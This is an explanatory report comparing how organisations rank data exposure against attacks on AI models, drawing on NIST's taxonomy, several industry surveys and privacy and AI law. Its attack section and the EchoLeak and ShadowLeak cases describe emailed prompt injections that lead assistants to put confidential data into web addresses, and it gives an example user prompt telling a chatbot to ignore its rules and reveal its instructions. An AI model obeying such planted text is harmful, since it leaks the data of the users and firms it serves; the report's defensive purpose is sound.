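# Data exposure and attacks on models in organisations' AI security priorities

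## How does data exposure differ from an attack on a model?

Data exposure is an outcome in which sensitive information, such as a customer list or a contract still under negotiation, reaches someone who is not entitled to it, however that happens. A model-level threat is an attack on or through the model, the trained program that turns an input into a prediction or text. Several model-level threats can cause data exposure, so the two categories overlap. When surveys ask organisations what worries them about AI security, the protection of AI systems and the information they handle against deliberate misuse, the answers fall mostly into these two groups. More respondents tend to name data exposure, but that ranking is hard to interpret because the two answers often aren't alternatives.

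### What security teams protect, and with what

Security teams classify harm by which of three properties of a system it damages. Confidentiality means that only entitled people can read the information, so a stolen customer file is a loss of confidentiality. Integrity means that data and results are what they should be and nobody has tampered with them, so an altered invoice is a loss of integrity. Availability means that the system works when users need it, so a website that attackers have knocked offline is a loss of availability. Data exposure is by definition a loss of confidentiality, while an attack on a model can damage any of the three.

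A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits such harm. Six are common. Access control determines which people and programs may open which files, ideally on the principle of least privilege, which gives each account only the access its job requires. Encryption scrambles data so that a thief can't read it without the key. Data-loss prevention (DLP) tools recognise sensitive data, such as a card number in an outgoing email, and block or report its movement. Input validation checks that input has the expected form, such as a date in a date field, before a program acts on it. Logging records who did what, and patching replaces faulty software with a corrected version. All six are older than language models, and most work best on things with a definite form or place, such as a file, an account or a known bug.

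The usual vocabulary for attacks on models comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens (training or deployment), and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The system is either predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, or generative AI, which produces content such as text and images.

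The attacker's goals follow the three properties above: an availability breakdown, an integrity violation or a "privacy compromise", the field's term for what security teams call a loss of confidentiality. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, where the attacker wants to get round the owner's restrictions on the model's output. The attacker's capabilities may include control of the training data, the model or outside resources that the model will read, and the ability to send the model queries. The attacker's knowledge ranges from nothing beyond ordinary use (a black-box attack) to the full details of the training data and the model's design (a white-box attack). NIST intends to revise the taxonomy as new attacks appear, but the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues is still current.

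### The attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives its instructions and data as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw with the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which an attacker types database commands into a web form.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A shopper might tell a retailer's chatbot to ignore its rules and reveal its designers' confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. For example, an email could contain instructions for a mail assistant to forward certain messages to the sender. In indirect attacks, the user is often the victim.

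Poisoning is tampering with training or reference data so that a model behaves as the attacker wants. Gmail's spam filter learned from new mail, and around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead it so that later malicious messages would get through. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning more narrowly, as an attack on training. They cover tampering with the documents that a deployed system looks up in their discussion of indirect prompt injection. The broader definition, which includes reference data, is more useful for most organisations because many keep reference documents but never train a model.

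A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a face-recognition lock might work normally except that it opens for anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or a supplier can hand over a model with one already built in. Some backdoors persist even after the recipient trains the model further.

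A thief can steal a model by copying its weights file, which holds the numbers that training produced, or by collecting the model's answers and using them to imitate it. The second method is called extraction, or unauthorised distillation when the thief trains another model on the answers without permission. A competitor might subscribe to a firm's paid pricing tool, send it thousands of queries and train a rival tool on the replies. The taxonomy covers extraction but leaves attacks on the platforms that host models to ordinary cybersecurity. Breaking in to copy a weights file seems to be one of those attacks.

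Evasion means altering an input, sometimes crudely, so that a trained model misjudges it. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people in masks and some with deepfakes. US prosecutors later said a man had worn various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Evasion is a clear example of a threat to a model that need not expose any data, because the fraudster is after money and the attack undermines the integrity of the model's judgement.

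### Three positions an organisation can hold

Which of these threats matter to an organisation depends on what it does with AI. It may use someone else's AI service, such as an office assistant bought for its staff. It may build an application on someone else's model, such as a customer chatbot that runs on a rented language model and searches the organisation's own documents. Or it may train its own model, such as a fraud detector trained on a bank's transactions. A bank could easily do all three at once.

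Vassilev and colleagues observe that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and develop applications. They don't sort attacks by these three positions, so this report infers the placings below from who controls the data, the model and the inputs in each case.

| Threat | Uses someone else's AI service | Builds on someone else's model | Trains its own model |
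|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure without an attack on the model | Yes, e.g. staff paste in data that they shouldn't | Yes, also from the application's database | Yes, also from the training data |
| Direct prompt injection | Mainly the supplier's problem | Yes, if outsiders can query the application | Yes, if outsiders can query a language model |
| Indirect prompt injection | Yes, if the service reads outside content | Yes, if the application reads outside content | Yes, if a language model reads outside content |
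| Poisoning | Through the supplier, or through documents the service looks up | Also through any data used to adapt the model | Yes, through the training data |
| Backdoor | Through the supplier | Through the supplier, or through adaptation | Through data, code or outsourced training |
| Model theft | The supplier's loss | The supplier's loss, apart from any adapted version | The organisation's own loss |
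| Evasion | Yes, if the service filters or checks things | Yes, if the application does | Yes, if the model does |

An organisation that only buys AI services has no model of its own to steal. If its security chief leaves "model theft" unticked, that answer may be accurate, but a survey that mixes buyers with developers will record it as lack of concern. Indirect prompt injection can affect buyers as well as developers. Even a company with no data scientists is exposed to it if it uses an AI assistant that reads its incoming mail.

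### Where the two classes overlap

Data exposure often involves no attack on a model. For example, an employee who pastes client records into a public chatbot exposes them without any attacker. An attack can also reduce a model's availability without exposing data, as when an injected instruction makes the model carry out a long, pointless task.

Data exposure and attacks on models overlap considerably. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that extract personal details from a model's training data, and others that make an assistant reveal private material from the mailboxes or databases it can reach. They find that indirect prompt injection can serve at least three goals: disrupting the system, corrupting its output and compromising privacy. So the name of the attack doesn't determine the kind of harm. Even model theft fits both categories, since they class extraction as a privacy compromise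 and stolen weights are surely sensitive information. However, someone who ticks "data leakage" on a form is probably thinking of customer records.

EchoLeak is the standard example of the overlap between data exposure and an attack on a model. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security discovered this flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads an employee's email, files and chats to answer questions about them. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who had no account at the target organisation, could not put questions to Copilot, and could only send an email. The victim could be any employee who occasionally used Copilot for normal work.

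The attack began when an employee received an email containing ordinary-looking text and no malware. Later, the employee asked Copilot about something sensitive. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt alongside the question. This time the material included the attacker's email. The model followed the instructions in the email and wrote confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically contacted that address to display the answer, sending the details with the request. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't click on anything.

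Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the public advisory followed on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used it against customers. "Real-world" in Reddy and Gujral's subtitle therefore means that the flaw was in a real product, not that customers were attacked.

They also describe EchoLeak as the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to steal data from a production system. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) found it less novel, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. His rule is that prompt injection becomes data theft when a system has three features, all of which Copilot had: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out.

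*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the assistant to find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's web address. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated controlled tests. The request carrying the data left from the service's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have seen it.

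Reddy and Gujral match each step of EchoLeak to controls in NIST's general security catalogue. Input validation, spam protection and monitoring apply when the email arrives, least privilege applies when it is retrieved alongside internal files, and rules on information flow and network boundaries apply when the data leaves. It is harder to say whether these controls can stop prompt injection, and the attack got past several defences Microsoft had in place.

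### Which box should the respondent tick?

If a survey offers "leakage of sensitive data" and "prompt injection" as separate answers, a respondent who has just read about EchoLeak could choose either, because Microsoft's description of the flaw fits both. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Microsoft as attributing the flaw to "AI command injection", which is the route, and saying that an attacker could use it to "disclose information over a network", which is the outcome.

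EchoLeak's severity ratings focus mainly on its consequence, which would place it under data exposure. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, but according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* both records describe an information-disclosure vulnerability. *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), an entry in the security vendor Positive Technologies' vulnerability database, breaks the higher score down into a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and none on availability.

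Newer official definitions don't settle the matter either. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) issued guidance on incidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains how the guidance distinguishes cybersecurity incidents from control incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, because it has done something significant that nobody instructed it to do. Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, so EchoLeak would be a cybersecurity incident. But that category covers both data exposure and attacks on models, which are separate boxes on the survey form.

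Respondents who fear an incident like EchoLeak should accurately tick both data leakage and prompt injection. If the form allows only one answer, they should choose data leakage when the question asks what harm they fear and prompt injection when it asks which attack they fear. Many forms ask about "threats" or "concerns", which could mean either. If a hundred respondents all feared exactly this kind of incident, had to choose one answer and thought in terms of consequences, all 100 would choose data leakage and none would choose prompt injection, although they all fear it.

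Experience of actual incidents may push answers the same way. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from a 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants that traditional monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may not capture prompt injection. A company relying on that monitoring could discover that an outsider has its documents but have no record of the emailed prompt injection that caused the leak. It would very likely log the incident as a data leak and report it that way in the next survey.

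## Do organisations put data exposure first?

In most surveys that ask security staff what worries them about AI, more of them name data exposure than any attack on the model, in one survey more than four times as many. The lead tends to shrink when respondents can give several answers, and it can reverse when the question is about readiness. When the consulting firm PwC asked security leaders in 2026 which threats they felt unprepared for, they named attacks on AI systems most often.

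### The CSA and Google survey

The widest gap appears in *The State of AI Security and Governance*, which the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) published on 17 December 2025. CSA is a not-for-profit organisation that publishes guidance and research on cloud security. In summer 2025 it collected 300 online responses from IT and security professionals. Google commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and CSA's analysts interpreted the answers.

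The Cloud Security Alliance's press release *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports that data exposure was the top security concern for 52% of respondents, against 16% for regulatory compliance, 12% for "model integrity compromise" and 10% for data poisoning. If all 300 respondents answered the question, chance could easily move the 52% by six points either way and the smaller figures by about four, even in a perfectly random sample. Data exposure's lead over attacks on models is far too large for chance to explain, but chance could easily explain the two-point gap between model integrity and poisoning.

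The sample wasn't random, though. In Techstrong TV's *AI Security*, an interview about the survey, Hillary Baron of CSA said that the respondents came mainly from CSA's own audience, who already take an interest in cloud security. About 36% were in North America, 30% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and roughly a quarter in Asia. About 20% were top executives. Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud said in the same interview that he wanted to find out whether mainstream organisations, such as a bank in Belgium, were adopting AI. A sample of CSA's followers is weak evidence about such organisations. CSA's followers also work with cloud data every day, so a leak may be the first danger they think of.

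Press accounts disagree with CSA about second place. Security Boulevard's *CSA Study* puts compliance "a close second at 50%", and Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* also places it closely behind data exposure, but CSA's figure for compliance is 16%. The figures seem to come from different questions. CSA's four figures add up to 90%, which fits a question that allowed one answer, with the other 10% spread over smaller concerns. Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025) likewise describes data exposure as respondents' "primary" risk. But Security Boulevard gives 53% for data exposure, which together with the 50% for compliance exceeds 100%, so some respondents must have given at least two answers.

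Perhaps 16% put compliance first and 50% named it at all. That explanation fits the figures poorly, because data exposure would then have gone from 52% in first place to only 53% overall, with almost nobody naming it second. The press release may also contain a mistake. It lists compliance among the risks that AI introduces, which is odd because companies had to comply with regulations long before they used AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Governance* (2025), a blog post published the same day, groups compliance with data exposure as a "conventional" risk. Security Boulevard groups them the same way. Neither CSA's press release nor Google's summary gives the exact wording of the question, so they don't resolve the conflict.

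The conflict matters less for attacks on models. Both press accounts place prompt injection below data exposure and compliance, and Google Cloud describes it as far behind data exposure, although none of the three gives a percentage for it. The conflict does affect how far data exposure leads other concerns. If the 50% figure is right, data exposure is only slightly ahead of another familiar worry.

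### Two surveys with data exposure at 61%

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) surveyed financial institutions from 15 January to 1 March 2026 for *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026*. It gathered 340 responses from people who work in cloud computing, AI, cybersecurity, compliance or risk management, recruited through its members, partner organisations and industry events. Anjuna commissioned the survey, according to the CSA press release *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance*. Anjuna sells technology for protecting data and controlling AI agents, so a finding that AI risk is mostly about data suits its business.

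Respondents named what they considered the three greatest security risks of using AI. The most common answer, at 61%, was leakage of sensitive data through prompts, files, chat history or other means, followed by excessive permissions for AI agents and tools at 33%. Jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its owner's restrictions) and prompt injection were a single option, which 19% chose. Another 10% chose poisoning, and 3% chose model theft.

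The form offered several other options that involved data exposure. About 27% chose unauthorised access or theft through the connectors that let an assistant look up documents, 23% chose disclosure through the model's own behaviour (such as leaks of training data), and 19% chose exposure of passwords, keys and other credentials. A respondent thinking of EchoLeak, the emailed attack on Microsoft's Copilot, could reasonably have used all three answers on that one incident by ticking general leakage, the connectors and prompt injection.

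The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) concluded that the immediate danger comes from ordinary use of AI rather than attacks on models. One security chief described staff who didn't know the company's AI policy and put customer records into a public chatbot to reconcile them. The security team noticed quickly. CSA suggested that the low figures for attacks on models could reflect either growing confidence in models and their safeguards or more attention to immediate risks. The ranking can't distinguish between these explanations, and CSA treats the results as directional because participants volunteered.

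Anjuna's *Governance Is the New Moat* wrongly describes the 61% as respondents who cited leakage as their "primary concern". The figure counts everyone who named leakage among their three choices, including people for whom it came third. For the same reason, comparing this 61% with the earlier 52% doesn't show that worry about data grew.

Darktrace, a company that sells AI-based security software, also reported 61%. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* gives these shares for respondents' top concerns about the use of AI:

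| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Exposure of sensitive data | 61% |
| Violations of data security and privacy | 56% |
| Misuse or abuse of AI tools | 51% |
| Software vulnerabilities in AI tools | 49% |
| Unauthorised access to or use of AI tools | 39% |
| Model integrity risks, such as poisoning and adversarial attacks | 34% |
| Supply chain risks in AI components | 23% |
| Employees' unapproved use of AI | 19% |

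The shares add up to 332%, so respondents gave more than three answers on average. Darktrace's chapter on these results doesn't state the sample size or the maximum number of answers. The order varied by country. More than 70% of respondents in the US, the UK and Brazil worried about data exposure, while those in Italy and the United Arab Emirates worried more about breaking regulations.

Model integrity was picked by 34% of respondents in Darktrace's survey, compared with 12% in the CSA and Google survey. Part of the reason may be that Darktrace combined several attacks into one option. If CSA had merged prompt injection, poisoning and model theft in its finance survey, the same answers would have put the merged option at between 19% and 32%, depending on how many respondents picked more than one of the three. Darktrace's list also has no option for prompt injection, so respondents worried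 about it would have had to pick misuse, model integrity or the data exposure that might follow.

The controls these organisations reported match the order of their concerns fairly well. Darktrace found that 54% used data-loss prevention tools against the risks of generative AI, while 34% filtered prompts or otherwise checked the model's inputs and outputs.

### Do firms that build AI applications answer differently?

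Firms that build with AI might rank attacks on models higher than firms that only buy it, since those have no model to steal. An older survey, Microsoft's *Accelerate AI Transformation with Strong Security*, allows a partial test because it separates companies that use generative AI from companies that develop or customise applications with it. Microsoft sells both AI assistants and security products, and it gives no date or sample size beside the results.

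Data leakage came first in both groups, chosen by 63% of users and 60% of developers. Inappropriate use of personal data was also high in both, at 55% and 50%. Among developers, 32% chose malicious models, which presumably means models that arrive with harmful behaviour built in. Another 23% chose poisoning of training data, 22% adversarial prompt attacks and 20% model theft. More developers chose regulatory violations (42%) and excessive access for AI applications (36%) than chose any of these four.

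The test is only partial because the two groups' lists of concerns differ. The twelve concerns that Microsoft reports for users include inaccurate answers and overreliance on AI, but not poisoning, prompt attacks or model theft. A company that feared an attack on its AI assistant through a malicious email may have had no suitable option to select. Builders clearly put data leakage first too, but it is unknown whether they worry more than users about attacks on models.

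In the Cloud Security Alliance's finance survey, only 3% of respondents chose model theft as one of their top three risks, even though 44% of institutions had in-house AI in active or advanced use. Some of that AI may run on rented models, however, which would give those institutions less reason to choose model theft.

### Where attacks on AI rank higher

The Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 list of top threats to cloud computing places attacks on AI systems above accidental data disclosure. According to the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Emerges as an Attack Enabler and Target* (13 August 2026), a working group surveyed its own members to make a shortlist of 23 issues, then polled more than 500 industry experts on them. "AI System Compromise", a new entry that covers attackers compromising, manipulating or abusing AI systems, came sixth. "Accidental Cloud Data Disclosure" came tenth,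 down from seventh in 2024.

That isn't quite a reversal, because the experts were judging threats to cloud computing in general and the entry on data covers only accidents. Many of the other entries are causes of harm, such as poor identity and access management (first), insecure interfaces (fourth) and misconfiguration (fifth), and any of these three can let a stranger read a customer database. The list therefore spreads data exposure over several entries but groups attacks on AI systems, including those that steal data, in one.

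PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) is better counter-evidence because PwC asked directly about attacks on AI systems. Its research centre surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries from May to July 2026, just over a third of them at companies with revenues of $5 billion or more. Half of the security leaders identified attacks on AI systems as one of their biggest preparedness gaps, compared with 40% for cloud-related threats, 34% for breaches at third parties and 33% for ransomware. PwC sells security services, including ones that address these gaps.

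*AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that 52% considered adversarial AI attacks the biggest gap. *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026) reported that half of the security and technology executives ranked attacks on AI systems in their top five. PwC's wording supports Markovic. The 52% comes from a separate question about "AI-enabled" attacks, where autonomous botnets (networks of hijacked computers) scored 53%, and adversarial attacks and data poisoning scored 52% each. Since more than half of the same people chose each of these three answers, each can only be one of the biggest gaps, not the single biggest.

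PwC's label for that question is also confusing, because an "AI-enabled attack" is normally one in which the attacker uses AI. Poisoning is an attack on AI, and an attacker can add false records to training data without using AI.

### Why the results can all be true

An organisation may be well prepared for the threat it worries about most. A hospital, for example, might fear a leak of patient records most and have a rehearsed plan for one, but have no staff who have dealt with a poisoned model. Its security chief could truthfully name data exposure when CSA asks about worry and attacks on AI when PwC asks about readiness.

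When PwC asked respondents what was shaping their spending priorities, 51% chose data protection and trust, 46% defence against AI-enabled attacks and 45% the security of AI and autonomous agents. These figures add up to 142%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. PwC calls data protection the "top choice", but it led by only five points and covers far more than AI. Familiarity with the risk does not guarantee readiness either, as only 48% of organisations had fully implemented data-loss prevention on the main routes by which data leaves.

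An option's score also depends on the alternatives offered. Poisoning scored 10% in the CSA and Google survey and 52% in PwC's, but this doesn't show that fear of it grew fivefold in a year. In the CSA survey, the alternatives included data exposure. In PwC's question on AI-enabled attacks, the leading alternatives were other attacks and, according to Markovic, respondents could choose up to five.

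The number of answers a survey allows can change how risks rank even when respondents' views stay the same. Suppose 70 out of 100 respondents fear data exposure most and prompt injection second, and the other 30 fear them in the opposite order. If respondents could choose only one risk, data exposure would lead by 70% to 30%, but if they could choose two, both would get 100%.

The real surveys roughly fit this pattern. For each survey, the table compares data exposure with the highest-scoring attack on the model. The second column gives the sum of all the published shares, as an estimate of how many answers each respondent gave.

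| Survey | Answers per respondent | Data exposure | Highest attack on the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance and Google | 0.9 | 52% | 12% (model integrity) | 4.3 |
| Cloud Security Alliance, financial institutions | 2.8 | 61% | 19% (prompt injection or jailbreaks) | 3.2 |
| Darktrace | 3.3 | 61% | 34% (model integrity) | 1.8 |
| Microsoft, firms that develop with AI | 4.7 | 60% | 32% (malicious models) | 1.9 |

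The four surveys asked different people and used different lists, so they can't prove that the number of answers caused the change. The first row also depends on CSA's disputed 16% for compliance. However, an older vendor survey fits the same pattern. In Immuta's *The AI Security & Governance Report*, 55% of respondents agreed that accidental exposure of sensitive information by language models was a significant threat, and at least half worried about adversarial attacks. Immuta appears to have asked about each threat separately, so respondents didn't have to choose between them, and the gap between the two was at most about five points.

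Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. CSA and Google asked their questions in summer 2025, about a year before PwC. In PwC's previous edition, *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, leaders felt least prepared for cloud-related threats (33%), attacks on connected products (28%), third-party data breaches (27%) and quantum computing (26%). Attacks on AI systems weren't among the top four. But PwC reported that edition's results as a top-three ranking and the later edition's as a top-five ranking, which gives every threat more chances to be included. The extra places might explain why cloud-related threats and third-party breaches each gained seven percentage points between the editions.

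The share of leaders who chose attacks on AI systems rose from at most 26% to 50%. The extra places in the rankings probably don't explain the whole rise. The published rankings don't show whether leaders became much less confident during a year in which their companies adopted AI agents, or whether PwC added or reworded the option.

The two surveys' respondents also do different jobs. Many of CSA's respondents were managers and staff who handle security day to day, and they may see more careless uploads than model attacks. PwC surveyed senior leaders, many at very large companies, who have to judge whether their organisation could cope with something new.

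### What holds across the surveys

In all four surveys in the table, more respondents chose data exposure than any attack on the model. The order was the same across different sponsors, among financial institutions, and among firms that develop with AI, so one badly worded question is unlikely to explain it. But companies that sell security products paid for all four surveys, so the agreement between them doesn't rule out sponsor influence.

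The size of the lead is much less certain. It ranges from below 2:1 to above 4:1, and Immuta's figures suggest that it could nearly disappear if respondents rated each threat separately. A headline such as "five times as many fear leaks as poisoning" reflects the design of one questionnaire as much as the views of security staff.

There is especially little evidence on prompt injection. The finance survey reports 19% for an answer option that also covered jailbreaks, and Microsoft's older survey reports 22% for adversarial prompts among developers. Neither figure comes from organisations that only use someone else's assistant, which indirect prompt injection also threatens.

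A low ranking also doesn't mean that security leaders dismiss attacks on models, as PwC's 50% shows. Respondents chose what worried them most or where they felt least ready. None of these percentages measures how likely they thought an attack was or how much they expected it to cost.

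## Why do familiar data risks get attention and money first?

Organisations may put data exposure first because the law penalises it, they already have budgets for it, leaks come to mind easily, or spending on defences against model attacks buys too little protection. These explanations can all be true at once, and the evidence for each is indirect. The legal and budget explanations have the best support. Some of the psychological evidence counts against the idea that leaks get priority because they come to mind easily. In a standard economic model, a company can sensibly spend nothing on a serious threat if the available controls are weak.

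### What the law punishes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has made leaks of personal data expensive and hard to hide since 2018. Article 33 requires the organisation responsible for the data to report a breach to its regulator, within 72 hours of learning of it where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Where possible, the report must include an estimate of how many people and records the breach affects. Article 34 requires the organisation to tell those people too if the risk to them is high, unless encryption has made the data unreadable.

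Under Article 83 of the GDPR, an organisation that fails in its duties on security or notification can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for breaking the regulation's basic principles, which include keeping personal data secure.

These duties depend on what happened to the data, not how it happened. If an attacker had used EchoLeak, the emailed attack on Microsoft's Copilot, to take customer records from a European company, the company would have faced the same duties as if an employee had sent the records to a stranger. The GDPR's definition of a breach also includes unauthorised alteration, so it could cover poisoning if the attacker changed personal records. It wouldn't cover the theft of a pricing model that contained no personal data.

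US law is less focused on personal data. Every state requires organisations to notify people after certain breaches of their personal information, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, also requires them to disclose any cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The SEC's definition of an incident covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A listed company whose main asset was a model would therefore probably have to disclose the model's theft, even if the thief took no customer data.

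The EU AI Act deals directly with attacks on models, but it binds far fewer organisations. Most of its cybersecurity duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

| Rule | Main duty | Who bears it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Report breaches of personal data | Any organisation responsible for the data | Since May 2018 |
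| SEC disclosure rule | Disclose material cybersecurity incidents | Companies listed in the US | Since December 2023 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Test and protect the model, report serious incidents | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 15, high-risk uses | Make the system resist attack | Mainly the system's developer | From 2 December 2027 |
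| AI Act, Article 15, AI in regulated products | Make the system resist attack | Mainly the product's maker | From 2 August 2028 |

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must attack their own models to find weaknesses (adversarial testing) and must protect the models and the hardware they run on. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, but those that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Very few companies train models this large, so Article 55 can't explain what a typical bank or hospital does.

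Article 15 goes further, listing poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality among the threats that a high-risk system must withstand where appropriate. It doesn't name prompt injection, though its wording on manipulated inputs may cover some cases. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and scoring creditworthiness, but the Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category. It also exempts systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. Even after 2027, therefore, Article 15 would not apply to a bank's fraud detector or an identity check like the one people in masks tried to fool at ID.me. An office assistant that reads email isn't normally a high-risk system either.

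A company that buys such an assistant therefore has firm legal duties over personal data but usually has no duty under the AI Act to protect the model. This difference is consistent with the survey rankings, but it doesn't show that the law caused them.

The best evidence that legal duties influence security spending predates both EU laws. *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (Moore, Dynes and Chang, 2015) reports interviews with 40 executives, most of them chief information security officers (CISOs) and 31 of them at US organisations. IBM sponsored the study and found most of the participants. Asked for the top three drivers of security investment, the executives most often chose "perceived risk reduction" and compliance. Several said that invoking compliance was the most reliable way to get a project funded.

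A security chief can justify better data-loss prevention by citing a legal duty and a maximum fine, but can use the same argument for testing a chatbot against prompt injection only by claiming that the attack might expose personal data. Moore and colleagues' interviews suggest that this difference matters most where security executives lack support from senior management. Three of the four executives who reported this relied mainly on compliance arguments to get more money.

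The most effective executives tended to avoid that argument. One left compliance until last because he thought too many security programmes aimed for the minimum needed to pass an audit. Fear of data exposure also doesn't closely follow how strict privacy law is. Darktrace found this fear especially common in the US, which has no general federal privacy law.

The postponed duties will offer a better test of whether law drives priorities. If it does, attacks on models should move up the priority lists of companies that develop high-risk systems as December 2027 approaches, but not those of companies that only buy office assistants.

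### Who already has a budget

Data protection also benefits because organisations already budget for it. Thales (2026), which sells encryption and other data-security products, commissioned S&P Global's 451 Research to survey 3,120 security and IT managers in 20 countries, at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. 30% of respondents reported a dedicated budget for AI security, up from 20% a year earlier, while 53% reported paying for it out of existing security budgets.

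Salivio (2026), in *AI emerges as the leading global data security threat*, notes that existing budgets tend to focus on human users and the boundary of the company's network. Someone who wants to pay for tests of a language model from such a budget has to compete with renewals of tools the company already owns. That seems a plausible reason for delay, but Thales didn't ask whether it happened. The survey also doesn't give the size of the dedicated budgets, and one company could spend more on AI security from a general budget than another spends from a dedicated one.

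The same survey contains evidence that AI security does not struggle for money. When respondents ranked their top three spending priorities, "Security for AI" came second, ahead of every category devoted to data. Counting only first choices changes the order.

| Spending area | Ranked first | Ranked in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure security | 14% | 33% |
| Security for AI | 7% | 25% |
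| Identity and access management | 10% | 24% |
| Data security | 7% | 19% |
| Data-loss prevention | 7% | 17% |
| Data discovery and classification | 6% | 17% |

The survey split data protection into several options but kept AI security as one. Each respondent had only one first choice, so first choices can be added across options. Together, data security, data-loss prevention and data discovery were the first choice of 588 respondents (19%), compared with 227 (7%) for AI security. The top-three figures can't be added this way because one respondent could have picked all three data categories.

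"Security for AI" is also too broad a category to show spending on defending models against attack. Among attacks involving AI, Thales's respondents reported the greatest growth in those aimed at exposing sensitive data, so some of the money for AI security presumably goes towards preventing data exposure.

Companies also don't seem to lack products to buy. Respondents reported an average of six tools for securing AI applications, only one fewer than for protecting and monitoring data. These averages don't show whether any of the AI tools can stop prompt injection or detect a poisoned model, but they weaken the claim that companies put data protection first only because nothing else is on sale.

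Data protection has a clearer advantage because the losses it prevents are easier to estimate. A retail security chief told Moore and colleagues that his company held tens of thousands of credit-card records, and that exposing them could bring a $2 million fine as well as cleanup costs. The company also held hundreds of thousands of records with other personal details, so he treated the loss of these records as a top threat and could support that choice with numbers. He didn't think he could make a similar calculation for some other measures, such as deploying encryption. The cost of an attack that quietly distorts a model's decisions would be even harder to estimate, because the company may not know which decisions were wrong.

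Few of the executives relied on such calculations, though. When they ranked how they set priorities, industry best practice and formal frameworks came first, followed by past attacks on their own firm. Quantitative measures such as return on investment came fourth, and most of those who chose them put them third. Frameworks are structured lists of risks and controls. *A Large-Scale Firm Level Cybersecurity Posture Dataset* (2024) points out that they help a company decide what to buy but not how much to spend.

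If companies log leaks caused by prompt injection simply as data leaks, using past attacks to set priorities favours data exposure. People can also use frameworks to justify choices they have already made. One security chief told Moore and colleagues that his team often ignored the top ten risks in its framework and worked on the eleventh, which the team considered the most important.

### Does insurance favour data protection?

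Insurance could reinforce these habits if insurers covered data breaches but not attacks on AI, though current exclusions don't separate the two risks that clearly. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three. The first excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which can include defamation). The second excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

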